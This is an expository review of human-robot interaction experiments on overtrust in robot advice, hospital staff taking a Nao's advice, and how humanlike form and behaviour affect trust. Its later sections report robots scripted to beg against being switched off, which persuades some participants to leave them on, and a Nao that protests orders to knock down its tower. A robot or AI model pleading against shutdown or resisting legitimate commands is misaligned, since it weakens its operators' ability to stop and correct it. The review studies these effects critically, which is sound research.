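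Shape may also matter because people use it to infer a robot's role. Chang and colleagues describe an android built to look like a famous professor, which got people to do questionable things such as shredding documents or taking a USB key from a hidden box. The effect depended on their knowing who the professor was and what he had achieved. The android's face gave them a reason to go along with it, much as the delivery story did at the dormitory. An equally lifelike double of a stranger might not have had this influence.

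## Rejecting a robot's mistaken advice

In the best-known experiment on overtrust, people followed a robot that looked more like a sign on wheels than a person. Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016, *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*) let volunteers see how well the robot worked, then staged a fire to find out whether they would follow it.

### A guide robot in a smoke-filled building

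Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes an experiment with 42 volunteers, most of them college students, who didn't know what it was about. A hidden researcher controlled the brightly coloured robot that led them to a conference room, where they filled in a survey and read a magazine article. With some volunteers, the robot went into the wrong room and circled twice before finding the right one. With several others, it stopped moving, and an experimenter told them it had broken down.

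Artificial smoke then filled the hallway the volunteers had come through, setting off an alarm. When they opened the door, they saw the robot, now lit up, pointing them to an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked the doorway they had entered by.

Only three of the 42 left by the marked exit, Robinette told R&D World. Another 37 followed the robot's directions and two waited with it. Georgia Tech Research Institute writes that all the volunteers followed the robot, however badly it had performed earlier. It adds that the only people who questioned the robot's directions were those whose robot also made obvious errors during the fire, so the two accounts agree if "all" leaves them out. Some of them still followed its directions towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

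The robot had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side, red lights and a pair of white "arms" for pointing. Because people may not hear spoken directions in a noisy emergency, Robinette, Wagner and Howard (2016) looked at robots that show the way by moving, displaying signs or gesturing with one or more arms. People can evidently overtrust a robot that barely resembles a person. The researchers didn't repeat the fire scenario with a humanoid, but so many people followed this robot that a humanoid could hardly have attracted more.

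It is also unclear how much of this was overtrust. The way back was full of smoke, which is a good reason to try another exit. A robot that gets lost on the way to a conference room could also still have accurate information about where the fire is. The dark, blocked room is better evidence, because people could see that the robot was wrong. Measuring what the robot added would have required another group that saw only an illuminated arrow pointing to the back exit.

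This experiment can't show whether an adviser's body makes people trust it too much, because nobody in it received advice from anything without a body. Gombolay and colleagues, whose hospital experiment comes next, nevertheless cite it as evidence that bodies have this effect. They also write that every participant followed the robot, but three didn't.

Robinette's group suspects that the robot became an authority figure for people under time pressure. In the group's earlier simulations, which had no realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) describes experiments of this kind, in which people navigated a virtual maze and chose whether to use a robot as a guide. The difference in results doesn't show that physical presence matters most, because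 the real building also had smoke, an alarm and an experimenter somewhere nearby, and any of these could have made people less choosy about whom they followed.

In a later experiment, reported in *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023), researchers set off a smoke alarm without warning during a session with a robot. The robot then offered to lead people to a distant and less familiar exit, and 95 per cent of the 112 people tested followed it. The researchers tested people alone and in groups, with two approaches to designing the robot, and the result suggests that these differences have little effect on whether people follow a guide robot in an alarm.

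In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, Salem, Lakatos and colleagues studied the question in a home rather than an emergency. A companion robot either worked correctly or made errors, then made several unusual requests of participants. The errors significantly affected what people thought of the robot. That doesn't settle whether they would refuse it, since some people in the Manitoba experiment kept working for a robot they thought might be broken. Unusual requests are also a different test from bad advice, because a person can carry one out without believing that the robot is right about anything. The researchers varied how well the robot worked but not how it looked, so their comparison can't show whether appearance matters.

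### Hospital staff advised by a Nao or a computer

*Robotic assistance in the coordination of patient care* (Gombolay, Yang and colleagues, 2018) compared advisers with and without a body, and recorded separately how often people accepted good and bad advice. Twenty-four doctors and nurses played a labour-ward simulation that a hospital had developed for training. The player acts as the resource nurse, who assigns nurses to patients and moves patients between rooms.

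Each person played four ten-minute games. In two, a Nao robot gave advice, gesturing as it spoke, and in the other two the computer gave the advice. Both used the same synthetic male voice, and the same text appeared in a box on the screen. The buttons for accepting and rejecting the advice worked only after the voice had finished. The researchers told people to use their own judgement and didn't tell them that some of the advice would be bad.

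The good advice came from software trained on more than 3,000 decisions by seven resource nurses. To produce bad advice, the researchers made the software recommend the option it ranked lowest. Often that option was impossible, such as moving a patient into an occupied room. At other times it was possible but foolish, such as sending a patient to triage, where staff assess new arrivals, just after an operation.

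| Advice | Accepted from the Nao | Accepted from the computer |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 188 of 208 (90.4%) | 176 of 203 (86.7%) |
| Bad | 26 of 204 (12.7%) | 21 of 214 (9.8%) |

People accepted the Nao's bad advice 2.9 percentage points more often than the computer's, with a 95% interval from about 3 points less often to 9 points more often. They accepted its good advice 3.7 points more often, with an interval from about 2 points less often to 10 points more often. These intervals are rough because they were calculated as if 829 answers from 24 people had each come from a different person.

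An adviser that made people worse at telling good advice from bad would shrink the gap between their acceptance rates for the two, while one that made people readier to agree with everything would raise both rates. The gap was 78 points with the Nao and 77 with the computer, so the staff judged the advice equally well in both cases. If the Nao had any effect, it made the staff slightly readier to agree in general, and chance could easily have produced that difference.

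Gombolay and colleagues also conclude that staff adjusted better to a change in the quality of advice when a robot was advising them. Each person played two games with one kind of advice, good or bad, and then two with the other. In the second game, people who had already played one game with bad advice from the computer accepted 4 of its 60 bad suggestions (6.7 per cent). In the third, people who had just switched from good advice to bad accepted 9 of 51 (17.6 per cent). With the Nao robot, acceptance rose less, from 5 of 52 (9.6 per cent) to 7 of 49 (14.3 per cent). The researchers report that the rise was significant for the computer but not for the robot.

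The figures don't support this. The researchers give p = 0.036 for the computer, but their test statistic of 1.793 corresponds to about 0.07 in the usual two-sided test. More importantly, a significant change with one adviser and a non-significant change with the other doesn't mean that the two advisers differ. A direct comparison takes all the mistakes people made in the third game, both accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice:

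- Computer: 18 mistakes in 101 answers (17.8 per cent).
- Nao: 14 mistakes in 105 answers (13.3 per cent).

The difference of 4.5 points has an interval from about 5 points in the computer's favour to 14 in the Nao's.

People liked the Nao more than the computer, rating it as more sociable and more like a possible friend. They did not rate the computer significantly better on any of 37 questions. But their average trust was almost identical, at 4.22 out of 7 for the Nao and 4.16 for the computer. The quality of the advice made a much larger difference, with trust averaging 3.22 when the advice was bad and 5.17 when it was good. This fits the view that conduct matters more than form, at least for people who can recognise a bad recommendation.

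Gombolay and colleagues suggest that a robot's body sways experts less. They may be right, but they tested no beginners for comparison. The task also made disagreement easy. The staff rejected advice by clicking a button, so they never had to contradict the Nao aloud, and it didn't argue back. They also had the text in front of them and had been plainly told to judge for themselves. People had no such button in the Yale book-moving experiment, where the robot's presence did make a difference.

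The staff accepted bad recommendations from the Nao and the computer at similar rates. The Nao was physically present and looked somewhat human, so unless the effects of these two features cancelled out, neither made the staff much more likely to accept bad advice. A large difference would have been harder to interpret, because either feature could have caused it. Hinds and colleagues had worried that people who hand some responsibility to a humanlike robot would check its work less carefully, but the labour-ward staff caught 87 per cent of the Nao's errors.

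### Trust ratings and what people do

Much of the research on human-likeness and advice measures trust rather than whether people act on the advice. In *Effects of Anthropomorphism and Accountability on Trust in Human Robot Interaction*, Natarajan and Gombolay (2020) study both factors as influences on trust. Accountability is worth studying alongside anthropomorphism because someone who must answer for a decision has a reason to check advice, whatever the adviser looks like.

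*The Impact of Anthropomorphism on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Krishnamurthy, 2021), a doctoral dissertation, found that only extreme levels of anthropomorphism significantly influenced trust in robots. The robots' apparent gender and race had no significant effect. This is consistent with the possibility that a Nao or a Pepper isn't humanlike enough to show an effect, which the radar results left open.

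Gombolay and colleagues describe two earlier experiments with computer decision aids in which people's opinions of the aid again didn't match their behaviour. De Visser and colleagues varied how humanlike a pattern-recognition aid was. People thought the more humanlike versions were more knowledgeable, but the results on whether they relied on them more were inconclusive. Pak and colleagues tested an aid for answering questions about diabetes. Younger adults trusted the humanlike version more and older adults didn't, but both groups answered faster with it. Answering faster is an advantage when the advice is good, but it may also leave people less time to notice an error.

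### An expressive Pepper that starts to make mistakes

Gombolay and colleagues draw on their own results and earlier work on manufacturing teams to predict that people will grow more tolerant of an adviser's behaviour as it becomes more humanlike. Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026), in *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, argue nearly the opposite, that a robot's humanlike manners can make its errors more damaging.

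Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes* describes an experiment in which 50 healthy men each came to a laboratory for about two and a half hours to talk face to face with a Pepper robot. A hidden operator controlled the robot and followed a script. For half of the men, Pepper was expressive: it made eye contact, gestured, nodded and said things like "uh-huh" while it listened. For the other half, it followed the same script but stayed motionless.

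Both groups therefore sat opposite a robot with the same body, face and ABOT score. The researchers varied the robot's behavior, so the experiment isn't evidence about humanlike looks.

Every participant had three sessions with Pepper, each starting with four minutes of small talk about subjects such as travel or music. Two tasks followed. In one, the man imagined being stranded on a desert island and picked the most useful of three items, and Pepper argued for one he hadn't chosen. In the other, he ranked five paintings by preference, listened to Pepper's critique and could then change the order. The researchers counted from video how often he changed a decision to match Pepper's suggestion.

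In the first two sessions, Pepper stayed on topic and gave sound reasons. In the third, it made irrelevant remarks, defended its choices with illogical arguments, interrupted people and asked them to repeat themselves. These were lapses in conversation and reasoning, unlike the guide robot's mechanical breakdown.

Once the errors began, Pepper's influence on people's choices fell by more than half. Trust fell sharply whether the robot was expressive or motionless. Much of the fall in influence may be good judgement, since the robot's arguments in that session made no sense. The researchers would need a fourth session, in which Pepper argued well again, to find out whether people would reject its good advice because of its earlier mistakes.

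The order of the sessions allows another explanation. In the main experiment the errors always came last, when the men had been in the laboratory for some time and had done the same kinds of task twice, so they may have been tired or more settled in their opinions. When Topoglu and colleagues varied the order to check their overall pattern, they found support in the expected direction but called it "small".

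Accounts of the experiment disagree about whether expressiveness made the damage from errors worse. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* says trust fell faster and more dramatically with the expressive robot, and the journal abstract says expressiveness amplified the effects of errors. But *Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when It messes up*, an article for a general audience by Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026), says that errors damaged trust and influence with either robot, and that expressiveness changed how people's brains handled the errors. The article's headline goes further than its text. The text's more cautious account is better supported, and it leaves open whether people are more likely to overrule an expressive robot than a still one.

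### From the brain to the decision

The case that people penalize expressive robots more for mistaken advice rests mainly on a series of linked measurements. A sensor on each man's forehead tracked oxygen levels in the front of his brain, which rise and fall with activity there. The researchers concentrated on the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which monitors uncertainty and responds to broken expectations, and the medial prefrontal cortex, which helps people work out what someone else intends. They also took saliva samples at three points to measure oxytocin, a hormone best known for its part in bonding between couples and between parents and children.

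With the expressive robot, the measurements were linked in this order:

1. Men whose two brain regions worked more closely together during the errors had higher oxytocin.
2. Men with higher oxytocin trusted the robot less.
3. Men who trusted the robot less changed their decisions less often to match its suggestions.

The researchers didn't find this chain with the motionless robot. They infer that people saw the expressive Pepper's lapses as bad manners from a social partner and the motionless Pepper's as glitches. On this reading, oxytocin works as a warning signal, which would explain why it rose as trust fell.

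Krueger calls the analysis exploratory, meaning that the researchers searched the data for patterns rather than setting out to test this one. The links are also correlations, so a man may have lost patience with Pepper first and shown the brain activity and the hormone as a result.

The chain's absence from the group with the motionless robot is also not strong evidence that the groups differ. Suppose each link has a real correlation of 0.4 and each man contributes one value to it. With 25 men, a single link would be significant only about half the time. If the three links were independent, all three would be significant about one time in eight. The same chain could therefore exist in this group and go undetected. An analysis that used several measurements from each man would be more likely to detect it, but the experiment would still be small for a pattern with this many steps.

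Ayaz and colleagues acknowledge that all the participants were young men and that all of them met a Pepper robot. They want to test women, mixed groups, other cultures and other robot designs next. A comparison with a machine-like body would be especially useful. A robot arm that nods and turns towards the speaker might set off the same reaction, which would show that the reaction depends on how the robot behaves and doesn't require a face.

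In Hei, Gioumatzidou and colleagues' *Investigating Cross-Agent Trust Transfer* (2026), people made three drawings with suggestions from a humanoid Nao, while a machine-like robot arm carried out the drawing well or badly. Good advice from the Nao raised trust in both robots. Bad advice didn't lower trust in the arm, so people seem to have blamed only the Nao. The arm's own reliability had no significant effect on how far people followed the Nao's suggestions, although they relied on advice less and took longer to decide when both robots performed badly. Because the Nao always gave the advice and the arm always drew, the experiment can't show whether people would have forgiven the arm more easily for the same bad advice.

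### Humanlike software that people like but don't follow

The most direct support for the idea that people comply less with a humanlike adviser comes from four experiments by Sidney Scott-Sharoni, a psychologist who did her doctorate at Georgia Tech. People tended to like humanlike agents more but follow machine-like ones more, according to Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend*, published in December 2025. The agents were software, some with a voice, and none had a robot's body, so the experiments concern how an adviser talks and presents itself and are only indirect evidence about a robot's shape.

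In the first experiment, people answered trivia questions, saw the agent's answer and decided whether to change their own. The more humanlike they rated the agent, the less often they changed their answers, which was the opposite of what Scott-Sharoni had expected. As with the ratings of the PR2 guard, the ratings could be an effect rather than a cause, since someone who is sure that an answer is wrong may think the agent more human for making a mistake.

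The second experiment used a voice agent and moral problems, such as what to do when a restaurant has charged too little. People again liked the humanlike agent better but listened more to the machine-like one. Scott-Sharoni attributes this to people seeing machines as more objective, but that explanation fits trivia questions better than moral problems.

Scott-Sharoni's third experiment used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. She predicted that people would retaliate against a humanlike agent that failed to cooperate. People who played against a humanlike agent did become less cooperative over time, while cooperation with a machine-like agent held steady. This is good evidence that people may hold a humanlike agent to account, as the theory of anthropomorphism suggests. But a person could punish an opponent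 in a game without rejecting an adviser's recommendation, or the reverse.

The fourth experiment simulated a self-driving car, and Georgia Tech calls it the most realistic of the four. People didn't consistently obey either kind of agent in it. The university still concludes that humanlike agents were less effective across all the experiments and that "robotic beats relatable" when safety is at stake. The driving task matters more than the trivia for designing safety warnings, but it gives the least clear support for the university's conclusion.

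Whether it is good for people to follow a humanlike agent less depends on whether the agent is right. The labour-ward experiment looked at good and bad advice separately. If people reject both kinds equally, they avoid some mistakes but lose some help, and they are no better at catching errors. Similarly, a machine-like voice in a car might make a driver brake for both correct and false warnings.

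Other research on software finds little effect either way. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people took advice from several AI agents at once, and giving the agents more humanlike pictures, names and tones didn't robustly affect the accuracy of people's decisions, though some people felt more pressure to conform. The researchers suggest that an expert role or a sense of belonging to the same group might add more pressure than humanlike features alone. They also cite earlier work in which a human voice and confident wording made an AI seem more reliable, which would make people more likely to accept its answers.

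People may also accept a wrong answer because several robots agree on it. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch had accomplices give the same wrong answer to an easy question to see whether the one real participant would go along. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) summarises versions that replaced the accomplices with robots. Vollmer and colleagues found that children conformed to the robots while adults tended to resist. Salomons and colleagues, using a different set-up, found that people did conform. The 2025 paper attributes the different results to social relationships, the quality of the interaction and the set-up. This matters for a ward or warehouse that installs several identical robots, because robots running the same software can all make the same mistake at once, so their agreement is not further evidence that they are right.

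## Switching off a robot that objects

The labour-ward staff could reject the Nao's advice with a click, and the robot never argued. Christoph Bartneck and his colleagues at Eindhoven University of Technology ran experiments in which robots did protest, first against electric shocks and later against being switched off. Every participant told to go ahead did so. A later German experiment left the decision to the participants, and the robot's plea persuaded some of them to leave it on.

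### A Lego robot that asks for the shocks to stop

Bartneck, Chioke and colleagues (2005), in *Robot Abuse*, repeated Milgram's procedure with a robot in the learner's place. Rossmy, Völkel and colleagues (2020), in *Punishable AI*, describe the machine as a Lego robot. Twenty university students and employees acted as teachers. As the voltage rose, the robot shook its arms harder, and a synthetic voice said that the shocks hurt and that its circuits couldn't handle them. An experimenter in the room urged anyone who wanted to stop to continue, up to three times.

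All 20 participants went to 450 volts. They showed compassion for the robot, but the experimenter's urging always got them to continue. In Milgram's same-room version, which the researchers copied, 40 per cent of people went that far. Bartneck and colleagues concluded that the media equation, the idea that people treat machines as they treat other people, has limits, since people were readier to hurt a robot than a person.

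The participants may not have believed that they were hurting anything. Rossmy and colleagues note that people in other research questioned whether electric shocks affect a robot at all. Because everyone continued to the end, the experiment also can't show whether more people would have stopped if the robot had looked more human. Even if one person in seven would refuse to go on shocking a Lego robot, a group of 20 would contain no refusers about 5 per cent of the time. Bartneck and colleagues wanted the experiment repeated with androids and mechanical-looking robots.

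*Exploring the abuse of robots* (Bartneck and Hu, 2008) mentions a result that suggests human shape may matter. Mel Slater and colleagues gave the learner's part to a virtual human, which participants knew wasn't real. Everyone who couldn't see the character gave the highest shock, but only 17 of the 23 people who could see it did. The other six stopped for a simulated figure, whereas nobody stopped for the robot, even though it was on the table in front of them. The physical-presence view predicts the opposite. But different teams ran the two experiments with different scripts, and the groups were small.

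### A robot cat that begs

*Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2007) studied switching a robot off rather than giving it shocks. The robot was the iCat, a 38-centimetre tabletop robot with a catlike face whose eyebrows, eyelids and mouth move. Participants played the code-breaking game Mastermind on a laptop for eight minutes while the iCat suggested colours. The researchers varied whether its suggestions were good, and whether it asked politely to make them or insisted that it was its turn.

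Participants knew from written instructions that they would have to switch the robot off afterwards and that this would permanently erase its memory and personality. When the instruction came over a walkie-talkie, the iCat began to beg, asking whether they were really going to switch it off. To do so, they had to turn a dial, which slowed the robot's speech like that of the computer HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The speech sped up again if they turned the dial back.

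All 38 people in the analysis switched the iCat off. The table gives the average time from the instruction until the dial reached "off".

| | Insistent iCat | Polite iCat |
|---|---|---|
| Poor suggestions | 11.8 s | 17.7 s |
| Good suggestions | 15.3 s | 34.5 s |

People took almost three times as long to switch off the polite, clever robot as the insistent, clueless one. Turning the dial took less than two seconds on average in every group, so they spent nearly all the time listening to the robot or deciding what to do. The difference of 22.7 seconds is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 3 to 42 seconds. Only eight people met the polite, clever iCat, and their times varied so much that one or two slow people could account for much of the gap.

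IEEE Spectrum's *Good News* took the experiment as a sign that humans have trouble killing robots, although every participant switched the iCat off. Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time 'killing' robots* explains their compliance by saying that an observing scientist forced them to do it. But according to the published procedure, the experimenter was in a second room operating the robot, gave the instruction and put no further pressure on anyone who waited. Participants were free to leave the iCat on, so a single instruction from someone out of sight was enough to overcome whatever reluctance they felt.

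The iCat begged in every group, so the experiment can't show how much difference the begging made. The researchers varied only how the robot had behaved during the game, and the result supports the view that a robot's conduct matters. Bartneck and colleagues link this result to the social rule that people should return favors, which Reeves and Nass had found people apply to helpful computers. Participants may equally have thought it a waste to erase a good Mastermind player.

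### The same plea from a cat and a humanoid

*Does The Design Of A Robot Influence Its Animacy and Perceived Intelligence?* (Bartneck, Kanda and colleagues, 2009) compared two robots with different bodies. At a university in Kyoto, 27 people played Mastermind with the iCat and 35 with Robovie II, a 114-centimetre robot with a movable head and two arms about as flexible as a person's. Both robots followed the same script, gave equally good suggestions and made the same plea. The researchers expected people to hesitate longer before switching off the more humanlike robot.

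They found no significant difference (p = 0.48). Their test statistic, F = 0.50, is enough to work out how large the gap was relative to the typical spread:

- t = √0.50 ≈ 0.71
- d = 0.71 × √(1/27 + 1/35) ≈ 0.18

The 95% interval extends about 0.5 on either side of that figure, so a large effect of the body is unlikely but a medium one is still possible. All 62 participants evidently switched the robot off, since the analysis includes a hesitation time for each of them and the clock stopped only when the dial reached "off".

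Robovie's appearance led people to rate it as more intelligent than the iCat, even though they recognised that the two robots had played equally well. People in Eindhoven had hesitated longer before switching off a robot that gave better advice, but looking more intelligent had no detectable effect on how long people hesitated in Kyoto.

Comparing these two robots doesn't isolate the effect of a human shape, however, because Robovie has the more human outline but the iCat has the livelier face. People also looked at the iCat more often and for longer. If an expressive face and a humanlike body both make people hesitate, the two effects could have cancelled out. Robovie's size may also have mattered, since the researchers suspect that some people were wary of its moving arms. Giving the same plea to Robovie and to a plain talking box would test the effect of human-likeness better.

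### A Nao that objects and a Nao that stays silent

To measure the effect of an objection, researchers need a comparison group whose robot does not object. Horstmann and colleagues included such a group in an experiment with 85 people, nearly all of them students. Each person spent about ten minutes with a Nao robot, planning a week's activities and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. A hidden operator chose the robot's replies from a script.

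With some people the Nao was sociable. It made jokes, said it was looking forward to its birthday and claimed it had once eaten a pizza as big as itself. With the others it was functional, politely recording each answer and moving on to the next question. At the end, the experimenter told participants over a loudspeaker that the computer was saving the data and added, "If you would like to, you can switch off the robot." In half the sessions, the Nao then begged them not to and said it was scared that it wouldn't get light again.

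Thirteen of the 43 people who heard this objection left the robot on (30 per cent), compared with one of the 42 who didn't hear it (2 per cent). The difference of 28 percentage points has a 95% interval from about 13 to 42, so the plea clearly changed some people's decisions. The style of the conversation had no significant effect on these decisions, alone or combined with the objection. The Register nevertheless reported in *Uptight robots that suddenly beg to stay alive* (2018) that people are more likely to grant a robot's plea if it has been impersonal.

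The conversation did affect how long people hesitated. Hesitation time ran from the end of the announcement, or of the robot's objection if it made one, until the person first pressed the button. The averages exclude people who left the robot on.

| Earlier conversation | The Nao objects | The Nao stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | 14.4 s | 4.3 s |
| Social | 6.2 s | 5.1 s |

NDTV's *If a little humanoid robot begged you to not shut it off* reports that people who heard the plea waited more than twice as long on average. That is correct for the two groups combined (10.0 seconds against 4.7), but it wrongly suggests that the plea doubled the wait in both. Almost all of the increase came from people whose conversation with the Nao had been functional rather than sociable. After a sociable conversation, the plea added about one second, which could easily be due to chance.

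Even that increase depends on few people. The published averages for the separate and combined groups are consistent if the 14.4-second average comes from 14 participants. The standard deviation of their times was 15.4 seconds, larger than the average, so a few must have waited much longer than the rest. The 95% confidence interval for the average runs from about 5 to 23 seconds.

Horstmann and colleagues had predicted the opposite, that people would hesitate longest over a sociable robot that objected. They attribute the result to surprise. People who have heard the Nao chat about its birthday can already make some sense of an emotional remark, but a robot that has only recorded answers suddenly seems to have fears and a will of its own. People liked the sociable Nao more, and those who liked it more felt more stress afterwards, but liking had no detectable influence on how long they waited.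 By this measure at least, talking more like a person didn't make the robot harder to switch off.

The offer to switch off the robot was a choice, not an order, so leaving it on was not disobedience. But when participants rated whether the offer had sounded like a request (1) or a free choice (5), their average answer was 2.9, and their answers varied widely. Of the 14 people who left the robot on, eight said they felt sorry for it, six didn't want to act against its will, three said they simply had the choice, and two were afraid of doing something wrong.

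In Eindhoven and Kyoto, by contrast, participants were told to switch the robot off, and all 100 did so even though it begged them not to. The instruction may not be the only reason, because the robots, the countries and the words of the plea also differed from those in the German study. But the German result doesn't show that 30 per cent of an employer's staff would disobey an order to switch off a robot that pleads.

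The Nao had the same body in all four groups, so only its words can explain the differences between them. The result therefore doesn't show that people find a humanoid harder to switch off than another machine. Horstmann and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with robots that look more or less human, and comparing a robot with an electronic device that doesn't interact with people. It would also be useful to test a laptop that makes the same plea, because it might persuade just as many people to leave it on.

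### Sympathy for a real robot and a simulated one

Both robots in the Kyoto experiment were in the room. Seo, Geiskkovitch and colleagues (2015) instead compared people's empathy towards a physical robot and a simulated one in *Poor Thing! Would You Feel Sorry for a Simulated Robot?* People empathised more with the physical robot, according to the team's Robohub article for general readers, *would you feel sorry for a simulated robot*. The researchers found it hard to create a believable situation that would make participants feel sorry for a robot, and they worked with an art company to do it.

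The result fits the view that physical presence matters, but it concerns what people felt. It doesn't show that they would take longer to switch off a physical robot or be more likely to leave it on. The people who shocked the Lego robot did so even though they felt compassion for it too.

In an experiment by Kahn and colleagues, described by Rossmy and colleagues, the experimenters put a robot in a closet after children had played with it. All of the children thought it reasonable to put a broom in a closet, 46 per cent thought it fair to do this to the robot, and 2 per cent thought it fair to do it to a person. The children evidently saw the robot as something between a tool and a person. A broom doesn't talk or move, though, so this comparison also can't show whether the robot's looks or its behaviour made the difference.

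A robot's behavior as it shuts down might also affect sympathy. *It was Tragic* (2025) examines how people experience a standard turn-off and a specially designed one. In Eindhoven, the iCat's slowing voice probably had little influence, because people turned the dial so quickly once they had started.

### What people think about while they hesitate

Bartneck and his colleagues used hesitation to measure how alive a robot seemed. In Eindhoven they had no independent check on this measure, because they didn't ask participants whether the iCat seemed alive. In Kyoto they did ask, and the ratings didn't correlate significantly with hesitation time. With 62 people, any correlation stronger than about 0.25 would have been significant, so people who saw the robot as more alive can't have waited much longer than the others in that experiment. *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet* (Riddoch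 and Cross, 2021) reports that Bartneck later acknowledged that the assumption behind the measure had no empirical basis and was meant to stimulate discussion.

Riddoch and Cross asked adults in Glasgow to hit a Pepper robot with a metal mallet. Each person first spent about ten minutes with the robot, mostly watching it perform and taking notes, but also telling it what to add to a shopping list. The experimenter then handed them safety goggles and the mallet. She said that this Pepper would break safely, that the laboratory wanted to know what happens when someone has to disable a malfunctioning robot, and that they should give it one hard hit on the head. Only three people refused, and she stopped the others as soon as they stood up to do it.

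The researchers timed how long people took to start standing up and then interviewed them about what they had been thinking. The table lists some of the thoughts from the 65 usable interviews. One person could mention several.

| What people mentioned | People (of 65) |
|---|---|
| Needing time to take in the task | 30 |
| The cost of the robot | 25 |
| The weight of the mallet, or surprise that it was real | 18 |
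| A feeling of connection with Pepper | 16 |
| Worry that Pepper might react | 13 |
| Suspicion that the instruction was a joke | 6 |
| Suspicion that it was a test of their morality | 4 |

Sympathy was therefore only one of several reasons to hesitate. About half of the participants (33) spoke of Pepper as a social presence or as having a gender, emotions or the ability to feel pain, but fewer than half that number felt a connection with it. Seven people thought about how to do the most damage, so measuring how long someone hesitates doesn't reveal whether they pity the robot or are planning the hardest possible blow.

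Authority seems to better explain why people got up than why they waited. Thirty-seven said they hadn't wanted to hit Pepper but had believed it was an essential part of the experiment. One participant said they would have refused if the experimenter had asked them at home. Three recalled Milgram's experiments and wondered whether the researchers were testing their obedience, which would make them hesitate longer for reasons unrelated to robots.

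In an earlier experiment, Bartneck and Hu told 25 students to "kill" a small crawling robot with a hammer. Some of the robots were set to follow a flashlight well and others to follow it badly. Students struck the clumsy robots about three times as often as the better ones. They may have seen the better robots as more alive, but they may also have thought them more expensive. The researchers couldn't examine hesitation because a camera fault had left most of the recordings without sound.

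Some evidence suggests that empathy does contribute. Riddoch and Cross cite an experiment in which people who tend to feel more concern for others took longer to hit a robot bug. Their own interviews can't show how long each motive delayed people, because the researchers didn't compare the times of people who gave different reasons. People asked to explain themselves afterwards may also leave out embarrassing motives or give ones that sound sensible.

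The mix of motives is probably different for an off switch. A mallet can destroy a robot that costs thousands, whereas switching off a Nao does it no harm, so cost should matter less in the German experiment. But people there still had to take in an unexpected offer and a startling plea, while Pepper had made no objection. Choosing to leave the robot on is better evidence of sympathy than the delay is, since most people who did so mentioned its fear or its wishes.

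The experiments also measured hesitation differently. In Eindhoven and Kyoto, the timing included the robot's begging. In Germany, it started after the plea, and in Glasgow, it stopped when people began to stand. The longer hesitation with the iCat (34.5 seconds) than with the Nao (14.4 seconds) therefore doesn't show that people found it harder to switch off a robot cat than a humanoid.

### Operators and emergency stops

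None of these experiments tested trained operators or an emergency stop. The participants were mostly students or, in Glasgow, people who had never dealt with a Pepper before, and nothing bad happened while they decided. After a functional conversation, the Nao's objection added about ten seconds. That delay could be serious in an emergency, because a machine moving at a walking pace of 1.4 metres per second would travel another 14 metres. But someone who can see a machine heading for a colleague has a strong reason not to wait, and two Glasgow participants said they had agreed to hit Pepper to make sure such robots were safe for people's homes.

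Training might reduce the delay if surprise causes most of it, because an operator who has heard a robot plead during every drill would be less puzzled than a student hearing it for the first time. Being comfortable with technology may not help. Horstmann and colleagues report that the objection delayed technology enthusiasts but not other people, perhaps because the enthusiasts were curious about what the robot would do next. The evidence for that difference is weak (p = 0.077). The evidence that attitudes to robots mattered is somewhat stronger (p = 0.034), and the objection made no detectable difference to the people who viewed robots most negatively.

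Some of the German participants had more trouble with the switch than with the robot's plea. Pressing the Nao's button once only produced a status report, and people had to hold it down to shut the robot off. The experimenter had explained this before the session, but only 36 of the 71 people who tried to switch the robot off managed it at the first attempt. Eight needed between four and seven attempts, and 11 needed help. Hesitation time ended at the first press, so it doesn't include these delays. A badly designed button could delay a person who had already decided to stop the robot, whatever the robot looked like or said.

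## Insisting on a command that a robot refuses

In an experiment first reported in 2012, Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz of Tufts University had a robot protest against an order, and the person had to repeat the order or drop it. Their group later ran the experiment again with a robot that didn't look human, which is the most direct test of whether a robot's shape affects how people respond to a refusal.

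### A Nao that protests about its tower

Briggs and Scheutz, in *Investigating the effects of robotic displays of protest and distress*, told students that they would be giving a robot spoken commands to knock down three towers of aluminium cans, one red, one yellow and one blue. While the experimenter was out of the room, the robot, a Nao, put the last can on the red tower, raised its arms in triumph and told the student it was very proud of its work. When the experimenter came back and moved it to the centre of the room, the robot asked them to be careful around its tower.

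The experimenter then left again and controlled the Nao from outside. Each student had to have the robot knock down at least one tower and was told that knocking down more would test it better. A student could therefore spare the red tower without breaking any rule, though this fell short of what the experimenter had asked for.

In the first experiment, the Nao obeyed every order from ten of the 20 students, but protested when the other ten told it to knock down the red tower. It replied to the first order, "Look, I just built the red tower!" After the second, it said that it had worked really hard on the tower. At the third, it said "Please, no!", knelt, lowered its head into its hand and made sobbing noises. If a student gave the order a fourth time, it gave in and walked slowly to the tower with its head down.

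All ten students with the obedient Nao had it knock down the red tower, even though they had also seen it finish the tower and heard it say it was proud. Four of the ten students whose Nao protested left the tower standing. The paper gives p = 0.4334 for this difference, but the decimal point is in the wrong place. If four of the 20 students were going to spare the tower whatever the robot did, the chance that all four would be in the protest group is 210 in 4,845, or 0.043. This is the result of a one-sided test, which counts only results in the expected direction. The usual two-sided test gives 0.087, so the first experiment is weak evidence by itself.

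In a second experiment, 13 students worked with a Nao that would protest if they ordered it to knock down the red tower. One student never gave the order. Of the 12 who gave it and heard the protest, seven gave up the command, so eight of the 13 students left the tower standing.

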